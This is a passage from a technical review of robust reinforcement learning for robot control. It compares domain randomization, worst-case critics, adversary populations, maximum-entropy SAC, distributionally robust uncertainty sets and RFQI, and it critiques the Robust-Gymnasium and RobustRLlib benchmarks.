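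Leaving the training range doesn't always make a task harder. On MountainCar, A2C succeeded in 84% of interpolation episodes and 90% of extrapolation episodes. Packer and colleagues suspect this is because the extreme settings used to test extrapolation include many light cars with strong engines, which reach the hilltop easily.

In videos of the simulated cheetah, policies trained on varied bodies leaned forward and took short, stiff, twitching strides. This gait was slower, but the cheetah could recover after falling on its face. These were ordinary A2C and PPO policies, so the cautious gait came from varied training without any worst-case objective.

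### Minimum and average in the value target

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They modified maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), an algorithm that shifts its policy towards actions that a critic assigns a high value. Their robust version changes only what the critic learns to predict.

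Suppose the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $r$. The simulator computes the next state under three settings, such as three pole lengths, giving $s'_1$, $s'_2$ and $s'_3$. The policy then chooses an action $a'_i$ in each $s'_i$, and the critic's target is one of the following.

$$\text{Nominal:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s'_1, a'_1)$$

$$\text{Robust:}\quad r + \gamma \min_{i} Q(s'_i, a'_i)$$

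$$\text{Soft-robust:}\quad r + \gamma\, \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} Q(s'_i, a'_i)$$

With invented next-state values of 50 for the nominal pole and 40 and 20 for the other two, a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 50.5 using the nominal value, 20.8 using the lowest value and 37.3 using the average. The robust critic therefore gives a low value to an action that would end badly with even one of the three poles, even if it works well with the nominal one. During training, the robot moves only in the nominal environment. The other settings are used to compute the critic's targets, which requires a simulator that can evaluate the same state and action under several versions of the physics.

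The minimum applies separately at every step, as in the dynamic model, but every test kept the pole's length fixed. Mankowitz and colleagues also added a penalty for moving far from a reference policy, and all the versions compared in their main results include it.

They tested nine tasks with five runs each. In every task, the uncertainty set held three values of one physical parameter, and the test used three other values. Some examples:

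| Task | Parameter | Values in training | Held-out values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Walker Walk | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Cheetah Run | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |

Of the 27 held-out values, 24 lie outside the training range. The shifts are only in size, though some are large. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the robust version beat the nominal one in all nine tasks. The soft-robust version beat the nominal one in every task except Cheetah, but never beat the robust version. They publish the scores as bar charts, so the margins are hard to measure exactly.

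The paper doesn't explain the Cheetah result, but the choice of torso lengths may. According to the paper, the nominal model was always the smallest perturbation in the uncertainty set. If that means the shortest torso, 0.4 metres, the nominal learner trained on the length closest to the test values, while the soft-robust learner also averaged over longer torsos, which were further from them.

In other tasks, the same rule put the nominal learner at a disadvantage, because the learner trained at one end of the range and was tested at or beyond the other. When Mankowitz and colleagues set Cartpole's nominal pole length to the middle or longest training value, the three versions performed about equally. On Pendulum, the robust version still won clearly with the middle value as the nominal one. So some of its advantage came from better information about which poles to expect, but probably not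 all.

With three times as many episodes, the nominal learner did no better and sometimes did worse, which Mankowitz and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the nominal setting. They also ran domain randomization with the same three settings, on Cartpole and Pendulum only, and the robust and soft-robust learners both beat it by a wide margin.

The soft-robust result makes it unclear whether this comparison isolates the worst-case objective. The soft-robust version beat domain randomization even though it also averages, so taking a minimum can't explain its advantage. The advantage may arise because its critic learns from all three outcomes of the same action at once, while the critic under domain randomization learns from one outcome at a time, without information about which pole produced it. Two tasks with one varying parameter each are also a narrow basis for a general claim, especially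 since domain randomization roughly matched worst-case training on most of the later RRLS tasks.

Performance depended heavily on where the uncertainty set was placed. On Pendulum, the training values were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the test values ran from 1.5 to 1.7. The robust version improved as Mankowitz and colleagues moved the largest training value closer to the test values. On Cartpole, they lengthened the longest training pole to 3.5 metres for tests between 2.0 and 2.3 metres, and performance dropped, though it stayed above the nominal learner's. A designer who doesn't know the real system's approximate parameter values can make the set too small or too large.

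### One adversary or several

An adversary that learns its own disturbances seems to need less of this knowledge. But Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that training against a single adversary often fails to make a policy robust. In their example, a robot walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on north, the robot learns to lean north. It then keeps leaning when the wind stops, and a wind from the south may knock it over.

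RAP (robustness via adversary populations) trains several adversaries alongside the controller and picks one at random at the start of each episode. That adversary adds a small disturbance to every action, and it learns only from its own episodes. If the controller learns to steer north to counter one adversary, another can learn to exploit this by pushing it further north.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues tested each controller against adversaries from other training runs. Controllers trained with one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, while those trained with three did well against both their own and the others. The reward at the end of training would not have revealed the overfitting, since it reflects only performance against adversaries from the same run.

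They then ran held-out tests with changes that the adversaries probably could not imitate, raising the friction on some body parts and lowering it on others. PPO was the base learner throughout, and each score is an average over ten seeds.

| Task | Plain PPO | Domain randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
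| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

On Hopper, a policy trained against three adversaries scored more than three times as high as plain PPO when friction changed, even though the adversaries had disturbed only the motors. NR-MDP, which uses a single adversary, did worse than nominal learners on most RRLS tasks, but the changes in mass and friction there were far larger. The gains on the other two tasks are modest, and on Ant the number of adversaries hardly matters.

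However, Vinitsky and colleagues chose each method's training settings by its average score on a validation set with altered masses and friction, so the friction changes were partly anticipated. The adversaries never varied mass or friction, but this selection favored settings that happened to cope with changes in them. A designer facing an unknown change would have no such validation set.

Domain randomization lost on HalfCheetah because its training range, 0.1 to 0.9 times normal friction, excluded normal friction. Even within that range it scored 3,864, while plain PPO, trained only at normal friction, scored 5,659. The policy had specialized in very slippery floors and did worse everywhere else. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. A result such as "adversaries beat domain randomization" can therefore depend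 on one badly chosen training range.

### Balancing a pole under unfamiliar disturbances

RAP did worse in a later comparison on a simpler task. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) tested PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP on balancing a pole on a cart in the safe-control-gym simulation suite. PPO and SAC trained from random starting positions with no disturbance, while RARL and RAP also trained against their adversaries.

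The tests added white noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse or a repeating wave. Each disturbance acted on the tip of the pole as an external force, on the cart's commanded force, or on the sensor readings. None of the four methods had trained on these particular patterns. The best performers were:

| Disturbance | External force | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | PPO, slightly | RARL | PPO |
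| Step | PPO, slightly | PPO | PPO |
| Impulse | PPO | PPO and SAC | No effect on any method |
| Sawtooth or triangle wave | Little difference; RARL at low amplitudes | PPO | All methods fail quickly |

Overall, PPO was the most robust, RARL and SAC came next, and RAP was often less stable than either. PPO kept the pole up through sudden steps of up to 5 newtons in the commanded force, well beyond what the others could handle.

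Glossop averaged the reward over the length of each run, so a policy that dropped the pole quickly could score higher than one that struggled for longer. She points out that this inflated SAC's scores under strong step disturbances. This flaw doesn't seem to explain PPO's lead, since her recordings show PPO stabilizing the cart under a 4.5-newton step while SAC fails. But the 25 test runs at each disturbance level all started from the same state, and they don't measure how much the ranking would change with other training seeds.

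The study also doesn't show that disturbed training is useless in general. Balancing a pole is so easy to learn without disturbances that an adversary may hinder training more than it helps in use. When Glossop trained PPO and RAP with white noise, the policies trained without noise generally still performed best, even in noisy tests. Noise in the observations reduced the reward almost to zero. Longer training did not fix PPO's results with noisy external forces, and Glossop suggests that the network may have lacked the capacity to learn the cart and the noise together. As with EPOpt and A2C, the robust objective can't help a policy that hasn't learned the task.

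### SAC as a "non-robust" baseline

All these comparisons assume that the ordinary learner has no robustness of its own. For SAC, this is questionable. It belongs to a family called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for acting randomly as well as for earning return. Over an episode of $T$ steps, it maximizes

$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; P, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t \mid s_t]\right],$$

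where the entropy $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ measures how random the choice of action is, and $\alpha$ sets how much that randomness is worth. A policy trained this way tends to learn many routes to the same goal. If an obstacle blocks one of them, some of the others may still work.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into a theorem. For positive rewards and $\alpha = 1$, they prove that

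$$\min_{\tilde P \in \mathcal{U}(\pi)} J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; \tilde P, r) \;\ge\; T \exp\big(J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; P_0, \bar r)\big), \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a].$$

The left side is a worst-case score for the original reward $r$. The right side depends only on the nominal model, so a learner can raise it without an adversary. It uses a different reward, $\bar r$, which is more pessimistic because the logarithm flattens high rewards. The uncertainty set that the theorem covers is

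$$\mathcal{U}(\pi) = \left\{\tilde P : \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P_0}\left[\sum_{t} \log \iint \frac{P_0(s' \mid s_t, a')}{\tilde P(s' \mid s_t, a')}\, da'\, ds'\right] \le B\right\}.$$

The ratio becomes large when the changed environment makes a formerly likely transition unlikely. $B$ limits the total change, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, $B$ is at least the policy's expected entropy multiplied by $T$, so a more random policy has a larger guaranteed set. In an example with Gaussian noise, the adversary increases the noise and shifts the next state by $\beta$. The condition becomes $\beta^2/2 + c \le B$ for a constant $c$, so the allowed shift grows roughly with the square root of $B$.

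This set differs from the ranges of mass and friction in most benchmarks. The theorem needs transitions with finite entropy, which means some randomness in the physics. Standard MuJoCo tasks have none, since the same state and action always lead to the same next state. Making the torso heavier makes the old next state impossible, so the ratio has no bound. The theorem therefore doesn't cover even a small change of this kind. Eysenbach and Levine also say they don't know how their set relates to the more common ones based on statistical distance.

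The change of reward matters just as much. Practitioners normally run SAC on the task's own reward, not on $\bar r$, and Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Solving $\bar r$ for the original reward shows that, if the physics is equally random everywhere, a learner trained on reward $r$ has a guarantee for a reward proportional to $e^{T r}$. With $T = 1{,}000$ steps, an increase of 0.01 in $r$ multiplies that reward by about 22,000, so the guarantee covers a quantity very different from the task's return.

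The experiments support treating SAC as partly robust more strongly than the theorem does. On a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Maximum-entropy and standard policies both succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither worked beyond that. On tasks with changed masses, maximum-entropy training with a large $\alpha$ did at least as well as NR-MDP. In a pushing task where the puck jumped sideways after 20 steps, only the policy with the largest $\alpha$ withstood large jumps.

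The robustness of a SAC baseline therefore depends on $\alpha$, which many implementations tune automatically. Because SAC may already be partly robust, a robust method that beats it could have a larger gain over a learner without entropy. When a SAC-based robust method beats TD3-based methods, as IWOCS did, entropy may explain part of the gain. The same applies to the 2026 benchmark results that compare SAC-based methods with PPO-based ones. However, entropy does not guarantee an advantage, and SAC did not outperform PPO in Glossop's tests.

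Later work has narrowed down where the robustness comes from. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward changes this kind of training guards against. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) describes a version of SAC that still encourages random actions but no longer counts future randomness as reward. This version still coped with a new L-shaped obstacle in a small navigation task, so the entropy bonus in the return may be unnecessary for robustness, at least to changes of that sort.

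*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that combining entropy with penalties for failure allowed safe operation under stronger action noise than in training. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), more entropy improved robustness to noisy observations in two chaotic systems, but in one of them robustness declined after a certain point. According to the analysis in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), random actions protect against an adversary with local information, while visiting varied states protects against one that knows the whole situation. Visiting varied states may matter more when a change blocks one particular place, but the SAC objective doesn't reward it directly.

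## Distributionally robust value learning and the shifts its uncertainty sets leave out

The robust methods described so far mostly learn from altered simulators or from an adversary that interferes with the robot. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning can instead collect data only in the nominal model and calculate how much return the learner would lose in the worst nearby model. A statistical distance determines which models count as nearby. Under one of the most common distances, a slightly heavier robot is further from the nominal model than a robot that collapses at random, on average one step in five.

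### Distances between next-state distributions

For each state $s$ and action $a$, the nominal model gives a distribution $P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)$ over next states. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of it:

$$\mathcal{U}_{s,a} = \{P : D(P, P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \rho\}.$$

These sets are rectangular, with a separate worst case for each state and action. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study four choices of $D$, including these three:

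$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |P(s') - P_0(s')|, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{s'} P(s') \log\frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')},$$

$$D_{\text{W}} = \min_{\nu} \sum_{x,y} d(x,y)\, \nu(x,y).$$

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two probabilities of each outcome as a ratio. Wasserstein distance accounts for both how much probability moves and how far. In its formula, given here in its simplest form, $\nu$ is a plan for moving probability between states $x$ and $y$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between them. The fourth choice, chi-square, divides the squared difference in each outcome's probability by its nominal probability.

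### The robust update and its dual

The robust update replaces the nominal average of the next state's value with the lowest average that any distribution in the set can produce:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')], \qquad V(s') = \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The nominal average is 9. A TV radius of 0.2 allows 0.2 of the probability to move from the good state to the bad one, which leaves $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. (Reward and discounting are left out here.)

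Searching over every distribution in the set would be hopeless for a large problem. For KL sets, the minimum has an equivalent form with only one unknown number, $\beta$:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_P[V] = \sup_{\beta > 0}\left\{-\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_0}\left[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\right] - \beta\rho\right\}.$$

This is called the dual. Its expectation is over $P_0$ alone, so the learner can estimate it from nominal data without simulating another model. The exponential gives extra weight to low-value outcomes. In the example with $\rho = 0.2$, the best $\beta$ is about 6.67. The average of $e^{-V/\beta}$ is then 0.301, the first term is 8.01, and subtracting $\beta\rho = 1.33$ gives a target of about 6.7.

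The logarithm makes the KL target hard to estimate from samples. With one sampled next state, it cancels the exponential and leaves $V(s') - \beta\rho$, which is largest as $\beta$ approaches zero, so the target becomes the ordinary one, $V(s')$. A larger sample helps, but 20 samples from the example miss the bad state about 12% of the time, and the KL target is then 10, higher even than the nominal average. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) give the logarithm's nonlinearity as their reason for first estimating the whole transition model.

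### Outcomes the simulator never produces

The KL divergence of a transition model $P$ from the nominal model $P_0$ contains the ratio $P(s')/P_0(s')$, so it is infinite if $P$ gives any probability to an outcome that $P_0$ rules out. The models in a KL set can therefore change the probabilities of outcomes that are possible under the nominal model, but they can't add new outcomes. This restriction is called absolute continuity, and it applies to chi-square sets too.

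In a deterministic simulator, such as the standard MuJoCo tasks, any change to the next-state distribution puts some probability on an outcome that never occurs there. The KL set therefore contains only the simulator itself, whether the radius is 0.2 or 200. The robust update is then identical to the ordinary one. (With the two distributions swapped in the formula, the set would admit new outcomes. At $\rho = 0.2$, up to 18% of the probability could go anywhere.)

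Adding noise to the model lets the uncertainty set include shifted dynamics. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the next state is a deterministic function of state and action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shifting the mean by $\delta$ gives a KL divergence of $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a set of radius $\rho$ allows a shift of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.2$, noise of 1 centimetre allows a shift of 0.63 centimetres, and noise of 1 millimetre allows 0.63 millimetres. The allowed shift therefore depends as much on the noise level, which the designer may have set for convenience, as on the radius.

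TV sets do admit new outcomes, but they match changed physics poorly. Around a deterministic simulator, a TV set lets up to $\rho$ of the probability move to any state, however distant. A heavier torso instead moves the next state slightly every time. All of the probability moves, so the TV distance is 1, the maximum, even if the state shifts by only a tenth of a millimetre. Every TV set with a radius below 1 therefore excludes this change.

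Wasserstein distance fits the heavier torso better, because a small displacement counts as small. The four sets compare as follows for a deterministic simulator:

| Set | Small displacement at every step | Occasional jump to a distant state |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Outside | Outside |
| Chi-square | Outside | Outside |
| TV, radius below 1 | Outside | Inside if its probability is at most $\rho$ |
| Wasserstein | Inside if the displacement is at most $\rho$ | Inside if probability times distance is at most $\rho$ |

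The Wasserstein set has its own costs. Its dual, in the form that Xu and colleagues use, still averages over nominal samples:

$$\sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_0}\left[\min_{s''}\big(V(s'') + \lambda\, d(s'',s')\big)\right] - \lambda\rho\right\}.$$

For each sample, however, the learner has to search nearby for a bad state $s''$, and the nominal data may provide little information about the value there. The designer also has to decide how many metres of position error count the same as an error of one radian per second in joint speed. Optimal-transport methods for safe learning use the same kind of distance.

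Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object to uncertainty sets that allow jumps to any state. They point out that a gust can push a drone to a nearby position but not to an arbitrary one. With such a set, a worst-case learner will plan for the most harmful jump, however implausible. They start from a contamination set, in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability $1-R$ and an arbitrary distribution with probability $R$. They restrict the arbitrary part to states that the nominal model can reach in one step from the current state under some action.

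This removes the absurd jumps, but in a deterministic simulator the only alternative next states left are those that other actions would produce. The set then resembles the one in NR-MDP, which mostly failed to protect against changed masses and friction in RRLS. The next state that results from a heavier torso still lies outside the set unless some other action would produce the same state.

With a TV set, a state that the learner rarely visited in training can become critical in deployment. Ghosh and colleagues write that KL and chi-square sets have the advantage of avoiding this problem. This makes learning easier, but these sets avoid the problem partly by excluding every state the nominal model never reaches, including those a changed robot might enter.

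### RFQI's conditions and its algorithm

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which uses total variation (TV) uncertainty sets and learns from a fixed dataset. It extends fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which repeatedly fits a network to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

RFQI states four assumptions, which do not include absolute continuity. The first requires the data to cover every state and action that any policy would visit in the nominal model. Two others require the networks to be able to represent the functions they must learn. The last requires a fail-state, such as a collapsed robot that can't get up, in which the reward is zero forever under every model in the uncertainty set.

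The fail-state makes up for the missing data. With non-negative rewards, no unvisited state can be worth less than zero, so the worst-case model moves probability to the fail-state, and learning doesn't require the value of any other unvisited state. A fail-state suits Hopper, which can fall over for good, better than Half-Cheetah, which can recover from a fall and whose return can be negative.

RFQI starts with all values at zero and repeats these steps:

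1. For each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, compute the next state's value $V(s')$ from the current $Q$.
2. Train a second network, $g(s,a)$, to minimize the average of $\max\{g(s,a) - V(s'),\, 0\} - (1-\rho)\,g(s,a)$ over the data. This solves the TV dual for all states and actions at once.
3. Compute a target for each transition, $r - \gamma \max\{g(s,a) - V(s'),\, 0\} + \gamma(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)$.
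4. Fit the new $Q$ to these targets.

After the last round, the policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. In the example with values 10 and 0 and $\rho = 0.2$, the best $g$ is 10. The good outcome contributes $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ to the target and the bad one contributes $8 - 10 = -2$. Their average is $0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 2 = 7$, as before. Once $g$ is known, the target is an ordinary average over transitions, which avoids the KL dual's problem with single samples.

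Panaganti and colleagues prove that RFQI's worst-case value approaches the best possible one as the dataset grows, but their bound on the gap is far too loose to predict anything about their experiments. No policy's value can exceed 100 on the theorem's scale. With their discount factor of 0.99, a radius of 0.5 and a million transitions, the bound's sampling term is about 136,000, even if the factors for data coverage and network size are set to 1.

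### What RFQI's own tests measured

In the 2022 experiments, Panaganti and colleagues trained FQI and RFQI on the same nominal data and then changed the simulator. The practical versions of both algorithms restrict the policy to actions similar to those in the dataset. The scores below are approximate and come from the paper's text.

| Task | Change in the test | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 40% chance of a perturbed action | Not stated | 75% higher than FQI |
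| Hopper, mixed data | Foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, standard data | Joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, standard data | Joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |
| Hopper, standard data | Actuator range or thigh-joint stiffness | Similar to RFQI | Similar to FQI |
| Half-Cheetah, standard data | Joint damping or joint friction | Similar to RFQI | Similar to FQI |

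RFQI's gains on Hopper are large, and it obtained them without training on a changed robot, but they depended on the data. RFQI was more robust than FQI to a changed actuator range when trained on the mixed Hopper dataset, but not when trained on the standard one. The policy that generated the mixed data had trained with a restricted actuator range, which may have helped. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that RFQI gains nothing when the data are unrepresentative of the parameter that changes.

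The theory explains only some of these gains. On Cartpole, a 40% chance of a different action changes the transition probabilities by a total variation (TV) distance of at most 0.4, which is within the radius of 0.5 used in the experiments. The changes in stiffness and damping are outside RFQI's uncertainty set, because the simulation is deterministic and the TV distance is therefore 1 wherever they affect the motion.

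Something other than the worst-case guarantee must account for the better scores there, and the update itself suggests a candidate. In a deterministic simulator with a fail-state worth zero, the worst model in the TV set sends the robot to the fail-state with probability $\rho$ at every step, so the exact target is

$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,V(s').$$

This is ordinary FQI with a lower discount factor, 0.495 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The effective horizon, as Chi and colleagues call $1/(1-\gamma)$, shrinks from 100 steps to about two. A learner that relies less on long-range predictions may well suffer less when changed physics makes them wrong. The networks only approximate the exact target, so the shorter horizon may not be the whole explanation. Panaganti and colleagues used the same discount factor for FQI and RFQI, and they report no FQI run with a lower one, which would have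 been the natural way to check this explanation.

RFQI's results against other learners are mixed. Soft-robust DQN matched it on Cartpole, but needs data from several models in the uncertainty set. On Hopper, TD3 did well near the nominal setting, but its score fell faster than RFQI's as the environment moved further from that setting.

### Tabular tests in which only the odds change

Small problems with finitely many states suit these sets better, because a test can change the probabilities of familiar outcomes without adding new ones. In the Gambler's Problem, a player with a balance between 0 and 50 bets on coin flips and wins by reaching 50. Biasing the coin changes the probability of heads, but both results were already possible, so even a KL set can contain the change.

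Xu and colleagues trained policies on a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads and tested them on other coins. The nominal policy bets one dollar at a time, which they describe as the best strategy when the coin favours the player. Small bets let the coin's bias accumulate, whether it helps or hurts the player. With a radius of 0.2, all four types of uncertainty set include coins that land heads less than half the time, and the robust policies use a different strategy whose winning rate varies less with the coin. Policies trained using Wasserstein sets with larger radii won more often than the nominal policy when the heads probability was 0.5 or lower. At 0.6, the nominal policy was necessarily best because it was trained on that coin.

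When Xu and colleagues trained on a coin already biased against the gambler, the nominal learner found the same kind of strategy as the robust learners, and robust training made no difference.

In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm, RVI, on the Gambler's Problem and on Frozen Lake, where a player crosses a slippery grid while avoiding holes. RVI estimates the transition model while exploring and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. The baseline, UCB-VI, explores similarly but maximizes nominal return. Over ten runs, RVI with KL and chi-square uncertainty sets had lower regret than UCB-VI in every configuration and needed fewer episodes to reach a given accuracy. Its advantage grew with episode length. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the gain is hard to state exactly.

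Regret here is the total shortfall from the best achievable worst-case return over RVI's uncertainty set. The experiment therefore scores UCB-VI on an objective it doesn't optimize, and doesn't test the algorithms in a separately chosen, changed environment. Ghosh and colleagues also report that every algorithm's regret, including UCB-VI's, grew more slowly than the number of episodes. If that trend continued, UCB-VI's policies would approach the robust optimum too, and RVI's advantage would mainly be speed. UCB-VI can reach the robust optimum when it coincides with the nominal one, as it did with Xu and colleagues' unfavourable coin.

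The test is therefore weaker evidence about transfer than RFQI's older continuous-control experiments, which did change the environment. It supports the narrower claim that an algorithm designed for a worst-case objective learns to optimize that objective faster than an algorithm designed for the average case.

### Choosing the radius

The designer has to pick the radius, which the theory treats as given, and the same value has different effects under different distances. In the example with values 10 and 0, a radius of 0.2 lowers the target from 9 to 7 under TV, to 6.7 under KL and to 7.7 under chi-square. Under Wasserstein distance, if these are the only two states, the target is 7 when they are one unit apart and 8.6 when they are five units apart. The definition of TV also varies. Ghosh and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, which would make the TV target 8 instead of 7.

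These differences can change the policy. For a training coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, an uncertainty set of radius 0.2 includes coins with heads probabilities as low as 0.5 under TV, 0.495 under chi-square and 0.39 under KL. The best strategy changes at about 0.5, so the KL set contains clearly unfavourable coins, while the TV and chi-square sets barely reach them. Xu and colleagues found that their four robust policies behaved differently with this training coin and radius. When the training coin's heads probability was further above 0.5, all four policies matched the nominal strategy because none of the sets contained a coin that favoured another one.

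If the radius is too small, the real environment may lie outside the set and the policy may be almost the same as the nominal one. Xu and colleagues saw this with their smallest Wasserstein radii. If the radius is too large, the learner prepares for events that would make any plan useless. In the example, a KL radius of 2.3 allows a bad outcome with a nominal probability of 0.1 to happen every time. At a TV radius of 1, any action can lead to the worst state with certainty, so the learner can compare actions only by their immediate reward.

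Panaganti and colleagues tried radii from 0.2 to 0.6 and chose 0.5 for Cartpole and Hopper and 0.3 for Half-Cheetah. They don't state which environments they used to score the radii. If they used the changed simulators, they tuned RFQI with information about the test, and FQI has no comparable setting to tune. If they used the nominal simulator, the smallest radius would normally score best, since robustness has no benefit there.

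Engineers could replace some of this guesswork by measuring the gap between simulator and robot, but only with a suitable distance. They could start the simulator from a state recorded on the real robot, apply the same command and compare the next states. If the simulator is deterministic and the robot nearly noiseless, almost any error would make the TV distance 1 and the KL divergence infinite, whereas the Wasserstein distance would give the size of the error in physical units. Using one radius for all states would still be a compromise, because a simulator may be accurate while a leg swings freely and much less accurate when the foot hits the ground.

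## Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib: many kinds of disturbance under one protocol

Faulty sensors, late commands and weak motors can impair a robot's performance as much as an unexpected mass. Two simulator benchmarks test many such disturbances. Robust-Gymnasium, which Gu and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, has more tasks. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2026, compares more methods and adds late commands. In RobustRLlib, robust methods score about eight points higher than ordinary ones, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Perhaps half of that lead comes from the ordinary learners that the robust methods build on.

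### The same disturbances in training and testing

Robust-Gymnasium contains over sixty tasks, from a ball in a maze to a humanoid with two dexterous hands. The experimenter can falsify the state or reward the learner observes, alter its actions before they take effect, or change the environment. The disturbance can be random noise, chosen by an adversary, a shift in the robot's parameters, or an outside change such as wind. It can act at every step, once per episode, or at intervals.

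Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. In a "post-training" test, the disturbance appears only after the policy has finished learning, so it is a held-out perturbation. In an "in-training" test, the disturbance is present during both training and testing. They ran PPO and SAC both ways on HalfCheetah, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the states or the actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell further when the noise appeared only in testing. Training with noise therefore helped the policies cope with the same noise, whereas Glossop's pole-balancing policies generally did better when trained without it.

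The four robust methods went through in-training tests only:

| Method | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OMPO | Changing gravity and wind on Ant; changing torso and foot length on Hopper | Much worse than in an environment that stays the same |
| RSC | Linked changes in the position and appearance of a door or an object | Most robust of the three methods on these tasks, with steady rewards, but training may be inefficient |
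| ATLA | Same as RSC | Less robust than RSC |
| DBC | Same as RSC | Less robust than RSC |

RSC (robust state-confounded SAC) had an advantage because it was designed for this kind of test, whereas ATLA was designed for false sensor readings. In the door task, the door's distance and the height of its handle vary together, so a policy can learn to infer one from the other and fail when the two no longer vary together. RSC estimates which state variables depend on each other and generates extra training data without such accidental links.

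These four results provide little evidence about transfer. The methods were trained with the same disturbances they were tested on, and Gu and colleagues' account of the tests includes no comparison with an ordinary learner. OMPO performed worse when the physics changed, but SAC's performance might have dropped by more or by less on the same tasks.

The benchmark also includes an adversary that uses a large language model, which takes the task description, current state and reward as input and returns a false state. On Ant, this adversary lowered PPO's performance more than uniform random noise did, even though both disturbances stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. The adversary's disturbances may have been larger on average within those limits, which could explain part of the difference.

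### 220 changed environments

In RobustRLlib, by contrast, most methods train on the nominal task, and Chen and colleagues introduce changes only when testing the finished policies. The main comparison includes 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms, split between an online track, where algorithms learn by acting in the simulator, and an offline track, where they learn from a fixed dataset of about a million transitions. The researchers trained each algorithm with five random seeds and tested each resulting policy for 20 episodes in every test setting on its track, for a total of about 220,000 episodes.

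The 220 settings cover only two kinds of disturbance. Of these, 212 change the physics (gravity, body shape, friction, wind, or the strength of the motors or engine). The other eight interfere with the actions of a ball in a maze. No setting in this part of the benchmark corrupts the sensors or delays a command.

Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker account for 144 of the settings. For these three robots, Chen and colleagues multiply gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by the following factors, one quantity at a time:

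| Shift level | Factors | Position relative to the domain randomization range |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.9 and 1.1 | At its edges |
| Q2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | Outside |
| Q3 | 0.7 and 1.3 | Outside |
| Q4 | 0.6 and 1.4 | Outside |

The library's domain-randomized SAC trained on the same three quantities with factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Three quarters of its tests on these robots are therefore shifts in size, with changes up to four times as large as any in training. For plain SAC, the same tests are shifts in kind. (Chen and colleagues call the randomized version DR-SAC, but *DR-SAC* is also the title of a paper about a different algorithm, a distributionally robust SAC with KL uncertainty sets.)

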